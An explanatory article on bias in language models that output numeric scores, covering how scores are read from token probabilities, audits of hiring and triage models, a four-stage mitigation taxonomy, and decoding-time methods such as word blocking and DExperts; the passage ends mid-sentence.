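# Reducing bias during and after generation in language models, and why it is hard when the output is a numeric score

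## How a language model produces a score, and what makes the score biased

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing to predict what comes next, and this ability also lets it answer questions, follow instructions and rate things. When it is given a CV, an essay or a description of a patient, with an instruction such as "rate this from 1 to 10", it returns a number. Employers use these scores to choose whom to interview, and hospitals are testing them to decide who should see a doctor first.

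Such a score is biased, roughly, when it depends on a person's gender, race or other group membership in a way that the quality of the CV or the severity of the illness doesn't justify. Bias mitigation means reducing that dependence. Engineers can attempt it at almost any stage, from the training data to the finished answer. Many published methods act late, either by changing how the model picks its words or by rewriting the finished text. Researchers designed most of these late methods for sentences. Whether they help when the entire answer is "7" depends on how the model produces that number.

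### From logits to a score

Language models work in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes one raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The result is the token distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token. Compared with T = 1, a lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

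Decoding turns the model's token probabilities into text. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer ends. Greedy decoding, also called "temperature 0", always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks each token at random according to the probabilities.

For a rating, nearly all of this reduces to a single step. If the instruction is to answer with one whole number, most of the probability is on a few score tokens, the tokens that stand for numbers on the scale. On a scale up to 100, a number may take two or more tokens, and its probability is then the product of the probabilities at each step. For example, a model rating a CV from 1 to 10 might give noticeable probability only to 6, 7 and 8. With name A at the top of the CV, the logits of these tokens are 0, 0.92 and 0.41. Their exponentials are about 1,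 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5, so the probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. If we replace name A with name B, which suggests a different group, and keep every other word the same, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

Has the score changed? That depends on how the software reads a number out of the distribution.

| Read-out | Name A | Name B | Gap | With a pass mark of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
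| Most likely score token | 7 | 7 | 0 | both pass |
| One sampled score token | 6, 7 or 8 | 6, 7 or 8 | 0.35 on average | A passes 80% of the time, B 60% |
| Probability-weighted mean | 7.10 | 6.75 | 0.35 | A passes, B fails |

The weighted mean multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the products, so for name A it is 6 × 0.20 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.30 = 7.10. Any shift of probability from high scores to low ones lowers it. The most likely token changes only when another token overtakes it. If another 0.03 moved from 7 to 6 under name B, 6 would lead by 0.43 to 0.42, and the gap between the two names would jump from zero to a full point. With sampling, the score for any single CV depends on chance. In a pair of independent draws, one for each name, name A gets the higher score 45.5% of the time, name B 19.5%, and the rest are ties.

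The gap also depends on temperature. At T = 0.5, the same logits give means of 7.13 and 6.64, so the gap grows to 0.49. But as the temperature approaches zero, both distributions concentrate on 7 and the gap disappears.

A gap visible only in the mean is still worth attention if the probabilities below the winning token are more than noise. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models judge pairs of chatbot answers and checked the verdicts against human preferences. The mean beat the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, the most likely token produced a tie in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the mean still agreed with the human choice about 70% of the time. The models were judging text rather than people, but the results suggest that the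 lower probabilities carry real information about quality, so there is no reason to dismiss a name's effect on them.

Models can also write out some reasoning before they give the number. The score distribution then depends on the particular reasoning that came before it. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o scored single answers on the nine-point scale, the typical spread fell from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3 once the model wrote out its reasoning first. The mean and the most likely token are then nearly the same number. The name may already have influenced which strengths and weaknesses the reasoning brought up, and someone who looks only at the last token will miss that influence. To recover the full spread of scores, one has to sample the reasoning many times.

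The remaining option is a regression head, a small extra layer that maps the model's internal representation of the whole input directly to one number, such as 6.83. An engineer has to train it on examples with known scores. It generates no score tokens, so there is no decoding step.

### Three gaps, and how they come apart

The 0.35 in the running example is a counterfactual gap, the difference in score when only a group signal in the input changes. It equals s(x, A) − s(x, B), where x is everything in the CV apart from the name. Measuring this gap doesn't require knowing what score the CV deserves.

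A group gap, by contrast, compares real groups of people. The simple version is the difference between the two groups' average scores. A more demanding version compares people of equal true quality from both groups, measuring how far above or below the score they deserve each group falls on average. This requires a trusted measure of true quality, such as later job performance or an expert panel's verdict, and no such measure exists for most CVs.

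Any of these gaps can be zero while another is not. Suppose half the applicants in group A deserve a 6 and the other half an 8, while everyone in group B deserves an 8. Also suppose that everyone in group B, and nobody in group A, went to a certain evening college.

| What the model does | Counterfactual gap (name) | Gap in average scores | Gap in errors among those who deserve an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
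| Ignores names, takes a point off for the evening college | 0 | 0 | 1 point against B |
| Gives everyone the score they deserve | 0 | 1 point in favour of B | 0 |
| Takes a point off for the college, adds a point for a group B name | 1 point in favour of B | 1 point in favour of B | 0 |

The model in the top row is the troubling one, and it passes two of the three tests. The college works as a proxy, a detail that reveals group membership indirectly, and swapping names leaves it untouched. The model in the bottom row fails the name test although every one of these applicants gets the right score. (Its luck runs out when someone from group B applies who never went to the college.)

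Real models show the same kind of split. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models 9,346 descriptions of emergency patients, each in two versions, one with the recorded gender and one with the gender and first name swapped. The models assigned levels on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The swap changed the level in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Yet for every model, the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels differed by at most 2.4 percentage points. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated the female version less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version when the swap changed its answer. But among patients it placed at the same level, women and men were admitted to hospital at nearly identical rates, at most 1.3 percentage points apart. This check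 compares outcomes among patients with the same score, so it is closely related to the gap in errors defined above but not quite the same.

Many of the changed levels seem to come from the model's sensitivity to any edit rather than from gender bias. Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in only 2 of 499 cases when it received the identical text twice. But when Young and Matthews replaced a patient's name with another name of the same gender and race, it changed its answer 18.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% when gender and name both changed. These two rates come from different hosting services, so the comparison is rough. The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number.

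### What audits of scoring models have found

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) built about 361,000 fictitious CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly drew each CV's work history, education and skills from real-world distributions, and randomly assigned it a name that signals a gender and a race. GPT-3.5 then scored each CV from 0 to 100. Because the names were assigned at random, the difference between the group averages estimates the average counterfactual gap, so no CV needed to be scored twice.

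Women scored 0.45 points higher than comparable men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave multiples of five (an instance of number preference, a model's tendency to give certain scores whatever the input). The average loss of 0.30 is therefore more like six in a hundred Black men losing five points than all of them losing a third of a point. A five-point difference can change whether a candidate passes a cut-off. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of the CVs reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar White men, White women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

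In the 2025 journal version, An, Huang and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, and estimated the effect on hiring chances at roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower, according to the researchers' summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

In emergency triage, the gaps can be much larger relative to the scale. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) wrote up each of 205 real patients in twelve versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, with identical symptoms and vital signs. After they dropped the records with mostly missing data, 2,280 versions remained, and seven models rated these at temperature 0 on the same five-level index, where lower means more urgent. GPT-4o mini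 gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, a difference of two thirds of a level for the same symptoms and vital signs.

Five of the seven models showed at least one statistically significant difference by sex, race or the combination. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed none. In Lee and colleagues' figures, White men had the lowest priority in three of the seven models, once in a tie with Asian men, and Black, American Indian or Native Hawaiian men came last in other models. This contradicts the paper's statement that White men came last across all models.

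Reasoning before the answer shrank these differences. For GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. In *EQUITRIAGE*, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of changed answers in four of the five models, from 12.0% to 57.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the lopsidedness of DeepSeek's changes fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Reasoning plausibly weakens the average tilt but adds scatter, because a small edit at the start can change where a long chain of reasoning ends up. Patients who get a worse score because of the scatter benefit little from the smaller average tilt.

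The history of human discrimination does not reliably predict the direction of these gaps, which varies between models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models released between 2023 and April 2026 answer yes or no to paired CVs that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, said yes to White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black-sounding ones, and favoured men over women by 1.92 points. Every later model either showed no racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no racial or gender gap.

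GPT-3.5, then, preferred men when the answer was yes or no and women when it was a score out of 100. The CVs and prompts also differed, so the answer format may not be the whole cause, but finding no bias in one kind of output is weak evidence that another is unbiased. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested a third kind, salary estimates, by having five mostly older models estimate pay for 2,484 CVs in matched versions. Every model estimated higher pay for the male version under both recruiter roles tested, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions differed in more than the name, with phrases like "technical lead" in the male CVs where the female ones had "people manager". Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

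The direction of racial bias also varies between models. *FAIRE* (2025), another CV-scoring audit, found that GPT-4o scored Asian applicants' CVs higher than other applicants', while Llama 3.3 70B scored them lower.

### How things stand in late 2026

Most of the models above are old. Audits from the second half of 2026 suggest that newer models have small average gaps, possibly none, on simple rating tasks where only the name changes.

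In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on job applications, loan files and emergency cases. They combined twelve profiles in each field with forty pairs of names, and asked the models for ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Job applications with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White-sounding names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. In the emergency cases, the difference was 0.003 points.

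Results for pain ratings are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction. Every difference in rated pain was reliably smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10. That margin is wide enough to include the 0.35 of the running example, but on a set of 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences were smaller than a quarter of a point. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and in the first of their two experiments Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points.

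These results are good but narrower than they look. Gemini-3-Flash is also a recent model, and its changed triage levels still disadvantaged the female version 1.34 times as often as the male one. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), ten audit tools found bias in ten frontier models but produced conflicting rankings of which model was worst. Names are also a weak signal of race or gender, and Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their findings may not carry over when a model infers either from dialect, explicit statements or photographs.

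The measured bias also depends on how the score is read from the model. Vohra and Ravikiran ran their models at temperature 0, with reasoning switched off wherever the provider allowed it, and accepted only whole numbers, so they essentially measured the most likely score token. On that measure, the CV in the running example has a gap of zero. Across hundreds of applications, some will be close enough to the boundary between two scores that a shift in the probabilities changes the most likely one, so their average gap still counts as evidence. But an employer who ranks applicants by the probability-weighted mean is using a different score from the one they tested, and could find a gap where they found none.

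## The four stages of mitigation in the Gallegos et al. taxonomy

Researchers have not settled on names for the stages at which engineers can reduce bias. Much recent work on language models starts from the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), which sorts mitigation methods into four stages according to where they act in a model's workflow.

Pre-processing changes what goes into the model, either the training data or the prompt. In-training mitigation changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, through gradient-based training, which adjusts them to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Intra-processing changes how a trained model behaves at inference, when someone is using it, without further training. Post-processing changes the output text and works even without access to the model itself.

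The table gives one method from the survey as an example of each subcategory. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to weigh the other words in a text when it processes each word.

| Stage | Subcategory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Data augmentation | Copy training sentences with "he" and "she" swapped, and train on both versions |
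| | Data filtering and reweighting | Fine-tune only on the 10% of job adverts with the least gendered wording |
| | Data generation | Have people write good answers on sensitive topics, and train on those |
| | Instruction tuning | Put a favourable adjective about a country in front of the prompt |
| | Projection | Find the direction in the model's internal representations that tracks gender, and remove it |
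| In-training | Architecture modification | Insert small new layers, and train only those on a gender-bias dataset |
| | Loss function modification | Add a penalty when "he" and "she" get different probabilities |
| | Selective parameter updating | Freeze more than 99% of the parameters and fine-tune the rest |
| | Filtering model parameters | Set some attention parameters to zero, choosing them with a debiasing objective |
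| Intra-processing | Decoding strategy modification | Forbid the words on a list of offensive terms |
| | Weight redistribution | Broaden or narrow the model's attention after training, using a setting tuned for fairness |
| | Modular debiasing networks | Train a separate add-on for each kind of bias, and attach the ones needed |
| Post-processing | Rewriting | Find gendered words in a finished sentence and replace them with neutral ones |

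Two of these labels are misleading. "Instruction tuning" usually means training a model on examples of instructions and good answers, as in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), but Gallegos and colleagues use it to mean adding something to the input, such as a phrase or a trainable prefix. "Loss function modification" includes extra penalties but also reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Much of the general safety training behind commercial chatbots therefore belongs to the in-training stage.

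For the CV scorer in the running example, deleting the applicant's name before the model reads the CV is pre-processing. Fine-tuning the model until a CV gets the same score under names A and B is in-training mitigation. Moving probability between the tokens 6, 7 and 8 each time the model answers is intra-processing. A post-processing method like the ones in the survey would search the finished "7" for harmful words, and it contains none.

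### Where "intra-processing" came from

Three of the four classes are older than large language models. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented an open-source IBM toolkit for models that make decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Its pre-processing algorithms turn the training data into a fairer dataset, its in-processing algorithms train a fairer model, and its post-processing algorithms correct the predictions of an existing model.

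Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, argued that this scheme no longer fitted how people built models. Engineers had begun to take large networks trained by others and fine-tune them for their own tasks. Changing the original data or training would mean retraining the network from scratch. Correcting the predictions was still possible but made no use of anything inside the network. Savani and colleagues therefore proposed an intermediate class, intra-processing. An intra-processing algorithm takes a trained network and a dataset, usually not the one it was first trained on, and returns a network with less biased predictions, typically by changing its weights (the parameters that connect its parts).

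Their algorithms search for weights that maximise

φ = ρ if μ < ε, and 0 otherwise

where ρ is accuracy, μ is a measure of bias and ε is the most bias allowed, 0.05 in the experiments. The simplest algorithm, random perturbation, multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, computes φ on held-out data, repeats this many times and keeps the best version. A more elaborate one, adversarial fine-tuning, has to deal with the fact that most group fairness measures count yes-or-no decisions. Such measures change in jumps, so they provide no gradient to train on. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the bias in small batches of examples, and its smooth estimate stands in for the real measure.

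Savani and colleagues trained the same kind of network from ten random starting points on each of three datasets. The networks were almost equally accurate, but their bias varied roughly 3 to 25 times as much as their accuracy. This clearly supports working on the finished network, because the training recipe alone doesn't determine how biased a network is, and whoever downloads one has to deal with the bias of that particular network.

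The intra-processing methods did better overall than three post-processing algorithms on the same datasets, which cover reoffending, income and bank marketing. Savani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was somewhat uneven, because their methods optimised the exact objective used to judge it, while each post-processing algorithm targeted a single fairness measure. All the tasks were yes-or-no predictions from tables or photographs, so the results provide little evidence about language models that return a score.

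Gallegos and colleagues adopted the term and cite this definition, but they added the condition that there be no further training or fine-tuning. That excludes adversarial fine-tuning, which was the best of Savani and colleagues' three new algorithms at judging whether a face looked young. The survey's largest subcategory of intra-processing, changes to decoding, leaves every weight unchanged. Both versions of the class start with a trained model, but they have little else in common.

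### Methods that fit more than one stage

Gallegos et al. count prompt changes as pre-processing, even though a prompt acts at inference. Their stated reason is that adding words to a prompt doesn't by itself change any parameters. This can't be the whole reason, since changing the decoding doesn't change any either, and it belongs to a later stage. The difference is that a prompt is an input, and the stages follow the path from input to output, which only loosely matches chronological order.

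Following advice to mitigate bias "earlier" does not always require retraining the model. For example, an employer who deletes names from CVs before sending them to a commercial model intervenes at the first of the four stages without changing the model.

Changes to token probabilities occur at three stages. In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher. Some researchers correct the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them, for instance by combining its predictions for a text and for a gender-swapped version. In the running example, averaging the two names' distributions would give scores of 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.30, 0.475 and 0.225 for either name, with a mean score of 6.925. Gallegos and colleagues classify this as pre-processing because the corrected probabilities are the student's training data.

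An equalizing loss pursues the same goal during training. One version in the survey adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

R = λ Σ |z(x, A) − z(x, B)|

Here z(x, A) and z(x, B) are the logits for a text and its counterfactual, the sum runs over the training examples, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty, a form of in-training mitigation, is zero only when swapping the group signal leaves the logits unchanged.

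An engineer could also leave the model unchanged, run it on both versions of every CV, and average the two distributions before picking a token. That would be intra-processing, although it uses the same arithmetic as the distillation example. Averaging at inference applies the correction exactly, but it doubles the computation, and the gap returns as soon as someone runs the model without it. A student model keeps the correction wherever someone installs it, but may have learned it only approximately.

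Methods that involve training can fall under any of three stages. Engineers often freeze the original model and train a small addition to it. Gallegos and colleagues list the addition under pre-processing if it is a string of trainable values in front of the prompt, and under in-training if it consists of small layers inside the network, called adapters. They list separate modules for particular biases under intra-processing, although some of those modules are also adapters. The argument for classifying modules separately is that users can attach them or leave them out, whereas many in-training methods permanently change the original model. But an adapter on a frozen model is just as removable, so this difference doesn't clearly separate the two stages.

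Methods that delete parameters are also hard to classify. Gallegos et al. define in-training mitigation by its gradient-based updates, but they include methods that remove parameters after training has finished, such as dropping those that contribute least to the model's calculations. By the survey's own definitions, these methods look more like intra-processing.

### Two meanings of post-processing

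None of these cases causes as much confusion as the word "post-processing". In the older fairness literature it refers to numbers and decisions. Savani and colleagues describe a post-processing algorithm as one that produces a function

h: [0, 1] → {0, 1}

This function takes a predicted probability, such as a 0.62 chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and returns a yes or a no. It may treat borderline cases differently depending on the applicant's group. Other methods in this family return a corrected number. A clearer name for the family is score adjustment, because these methods change finished scores or cut-offs to meet a fairness criterion.

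The survey formally defines post-processing as turning an output Ŷ into a less biased output Ŷ′. Since Ŷ can take whatever form the task requires, this definition, read literally, would include score adjustment. But the survey's overview limits this stage to generated text, with rewriting as the only subcategory. Score adjustment is missing because Gallegos and colleagues chose not to cover general work on algorithmic fairness, so the omission is not evidence against it. They also note that the traditional fairness criteria apply without modification when a language model sorts inputs into fixed categories.

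In 2020, Savani and colleagues recommended intra-processing "when the prediction is over a continuous feature", which sounds like an early version of the claim that post-processing doesn't suit scores. The recommendation makes sense given their definition of post-processing, because a function that can only return yes or no can't produce a corrected score such as 6.75. But a different function could turn one number into another, so the limit comes from their definition.

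The older meaning is still in use. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses "post-processing" for its approach to group fairness on closed language models, whose weights are not public.

### Where later work draws the lines

Later work is least consistent about the boundary between intra-processing and post-processing. In *FairLangProc*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) built a toolkit that broadly follows the survey, with pre-, in- and intra-processing methods but no rewriting. They describe intra-processors as "very similar to traditional post-processors" and call them post-processors in their conclusion. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) drops the intra-processing class and counts modified decoding as post-processing.

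Yang and colleagues use only two classes, training and post-processing. They describe post-processing as finding and correcting biased statements during inference, using word detection or external knowledge bases. Yet their post-processing examples include training data that teaches a model about cultural differences and a method that combines several debiasing losses. Gallegos and colleagues would put these in the first two stages.

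Papers also differ in how they classify prompting. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups careful prompt design with changes to the token distribution. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compares four "post-hoc" methods, including prompting, on ten models. Both groupings are reasonable if the main concern is to avoid retraining, but they put an intervention on the input in the same category as interventions on the output probabilities.

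Projection is the technique whose place in the pipeline differs most between taxonomies. Gallegos and colleagues treat it as pre-processing because engineers can use the cleaned representations as the starting point for fine-tuning. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) counts the same techniques as "post-model" because they leave the model intact and adjust only its representations. The choice of taxonomy can change what a survey finds about the field. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 studies and found pre-processing to be the most common stage of mitigation, with 28 studies. Eleven of those used projection and would count as post-model under the other scheme.

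Gamboa and colleagues keep the four stages but classify chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as post-processing. This is odd when the output is a score, because the reasoning comes before the number and can change it, whereas rewriting starts only once the answer is complete.

These choices decide whether it is true that post-processing does not suit scores.

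| What "post-processing" covers | Who uses it this way | Does it fail on a bare score? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting finished text | Gallegos and colleagues | Yes, there is no wording to change |
| Changing finished predictions | Bellamy and colleagues; Savani and colleagues | No, predictions are what it was made for |
| Any change to outputs or decisions at inference, including decoding | *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* | It depends on the method |
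| Rewriting and chain-of-thought | Gamboa and colleagues | Rewriting does, reasoning may not |

On the narrowest reading, the claim is true almost by definition. A "7" contains no biased word, and the only sensible replacement for it is another number. Choosing that number fairly is score adjustment. If the model also writes feedback on the CV, rewriting can reduce bias in the feedback but doesn't change the score.

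If chain-of-thought is included, the claim becomes empirical, and there is evidence against it. In the triage experiment by Lee and colleagues, having the model reason before answering narrowed the gaps between groups. Under Gamboa and colleagues' scheme, that would count as a partial success for post-processing on a numeric score. Gallegos and colleagues treat an instruction to reason first as a change to the prompt, so in their taxonomy the same result would support intervening early.

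A method's stage is also a poor guide to who can use it. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov et al., 2026), a library with 14 mitigation methods, treats the access a method requires separately from its category. An employer who can only send text to a model and read its answers can still remove names from CVs, change the prompt and adjust the scores it returns, although these options lie at opposite ends of the pipeline. Averaging two token distributions requires access to the probabilities, and most methods that train or prune a model require its weights.

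## How blocking, reweighting and rewriting reduce bias in text

Without retraining a model, engineers can forbid certain words, make them less likely, or edit the finished text. Much of the evidence on these methods concerns toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language, rather than unequal treatment of groups. The two overlap because a lot of toxic text attacks people for who they are, but a model can also treat groups unequally in polite language. Toxicity is a popular target partly because engineers can measure it with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

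Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The nurse said that", and its probabilities for the next token are 0.80 for "she", 0.15 for "he" and 0.05 for "they".

### Blocking listed words

Blocking starts from a list of words that the model must never produce. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used a public list of profanity and slurs. Their software first converts every listed word into the model's tokens. At each step of decoding it checks which tokens would complete a listed word, and sets the logits of those tokens to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so softmax gives these tokens a probability of zero, and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion:

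p′(i) = p(i) / (1 − B)

B is the total probability of the blocked tokens. If "she" were on the list, "he" would rise to 0.75 and "they" to 0.25. When a listed word has several tokens, the software blocks only the last one, and only once the others have appeared just before it.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to a chatbot in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, using a list of unsafe words and n-grams. The chatbot used beam search, a decoding method that extends several candidate replies at once and keeps the most probable ones. Blocking removes any candidate that would contain a listed item, and the search continues with the others.

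The same chatbot also used no-repeat n-gram blocking, which has a confusingly similar name but is meant to stop a model from repeating itself, not to reduce bias. It forbids any run of n tokens that has already occurred. With n = 3, if the conversation already contains "in the morning", the decoder cannot follow another "in the" with "morning". A slur that hasn't occurred yet is still allowed.

Gehman and colleagues took the openings of about 100,000 sentences from the web and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue each one 25 times. Among the openings that were not toxic, 48% led to at least one toxic continuation. Blocking a list of words reduced this to 43%, while further training on non-toxic web text reduced it to 23%.

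This is partly because harmless words can combine into harmful text. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) blocked 403 words in a larger version of GPT-2 and gave it 1,225 openings that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of continuations with profanity fell from 53.5% to 34.8%. The share with threats fell only from 16.2% to 15.4%, since a person can threaten to hunt somebody down without using any word on the list. Stereotypes are even harder to block. In the nurse sentence, the stereotype comes from the word "she", which no sensible list would contain.

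Longer lists don't solve this, because they also remove more legitimate text. The list that Schick and colleagues used already includes "sex" and "nudity", so a model that can't use the listed words would struggle to write about sexual health. Xu and colleagues accepted some overblocking in the hope that the chatbot would find another way to phrase its reply.

### Making less used words more likely

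Diversity reweighting leaves every word available but shifts probability towards words the model would otherwise rarely choose. The survey by Gallegos and colleagues includes two versions, both from a study of artificial training data, *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023). The researchers had GPT-3 write short texts to order, such as a positive film review, and trained small classifiers on them. They wanted the texts to vary more.

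Their first technique, logit suppression, keeps count of the tokens in all the texts so far and penalises the 100 most frequent ones:

z′(i) = z(i) − min(7.5 × f(i), 7.5)

where f(i) is how often token i has appeared, in per cent. A token at 1% or more gets the full penalty of 7.5, which divides its weight in the softmax by about 1,800. Suppose that "she" stands at 0.2%. Its penalty is 1.5, and if "he" and "they" are too rare to count, the probabilities in the nurse sentence become 0.47 for "she", 0.40 for "he" and 0.13 for "they".

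This apparent reduction in bias depends entirely on what the earlier texts contained. If they were mostly about male surgeons, "he" might have a frequency of 0.2% and "she" might be rare. The same rule would then suppress "he" and raise the probability of "she" in the nurse sentence from 0.80 to 0.91.

The other technique is to raise the temperature. At T = 1.3, the highest value that Chung and colleagues tried, the token probabilities in the nurse sentence are 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. The tokens keep the same ranking at any temperature, so "she" remains the most likely word. Raising the temperature further also makes every irrelevant word in the vocabulary more likely.

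Across eight classification tasks, both techniques made the texts more varied but less accurate. For example, a review meant to be positive was more often not positive. Logit suppression reduced accuracy more. Classifiers trained on the more varied texts still did better than those trained on texts generated at a low temperature of 0.3, although combining the techniques didn't clearly improve them further. When the researchers simulated a person correcting all the wrong labels, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the most varied texts rose by 14.4 percentage points.

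The experiment did not measure bias. In their ethics statement, Chung and colleagues say only that diversification "might alleviate" biases copied from the model, and that some could remain. Raising the temperature may also fail to restore variety that training has removed. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared human reviews of 742 books with reviews by several language models. The average sentiment of the human reviews ranged from very negative to very positive, depending on the book, while Llama-2-chat's reviews were positive for nearly all of them. Higher temperatures, wider sampling and instructions to write as a particular person did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that makes models agreeable to users.

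### Steering away from a bias signal

Gehman and colleagues also tried a more selective method, vocabulary shifting, which learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic text and raises the logits of the non-toxic ones. It reduced the share of harmless openings with a toxic continuation from 48% to 39%, a little better than blocking. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) criticises the technique because a token's association with toxicity is the same in every sentence, which is also the weakness of a word list.

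Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, get a signal that depends on context by running two additional language models. One, the expert, has had further training on non-toxic comments, and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic comments. At each step all three models read the same text and produce logits, which the method combines:

p̃ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the correction. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so an equivalent form is

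p̃(i) ∝ p(i) × (p⁺(i) / p⁻(i))^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A token's weight rises or falls depending on whether the expert gives it a higher or lower probability than the anti-expert does. Grammar and subject matter affect both models' probabilities in much the same way, so their effects largely cancel in the ratio. To keep out nonsense, the method first discards the tokens to which the original model gives a very low probability, and corrects only the rest.

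Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "her" or "his", and both are harmless on their own. But "her" leads towards violence, so the anti-expert gives it more weight. This answers much of the objection to word lists, because the correction can apply to a harmless word when it starts a harmful phrase.

The same formula could work on the nurse sentence, with an expert trained on gender-balanced text and an anti-expert trained on stereotyped text. The figures here are invented.

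| | she | he | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Expert | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Anti-expert | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Combined, α = 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Combined, α = 2 | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues chose for toxicity, the model makes most nurses male. The formula contains no target, such as equal probabilities, so an engineer has to find a suitable α by testing. Overshooting does little harm when the goal is to reduce toxicity, because text doesn't need to contain any insults.

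In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used a large version of GPT-2 and 10,000 non-toxic openings. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13%. The text became somewhat less natural as measured by perplexity, a common measure that is high when a language model gives the text a low probability, and which rose from 25 to 32. Variety of wording hardly changed. Human raters compared single continuations and judged the corrected model less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. This difference is smaller than in the automatic test, probably because most single continuations from either model are harmless, while the automatic test counts an opening if any of its 25 continuations is toxic.

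About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to adapt the method and produce a substantial effect. The method even worked on a version of GPT-3 that exposed only the probabilities of its 100 most likely tokens.

Self-debiasing needs no additional models. Schick and colleagues run the same model twice, once on the normal text and once with a sentence in front that invites the unwanted behaviour, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". Words that become more likely after this invitation are suspect. For each word w, the method computes

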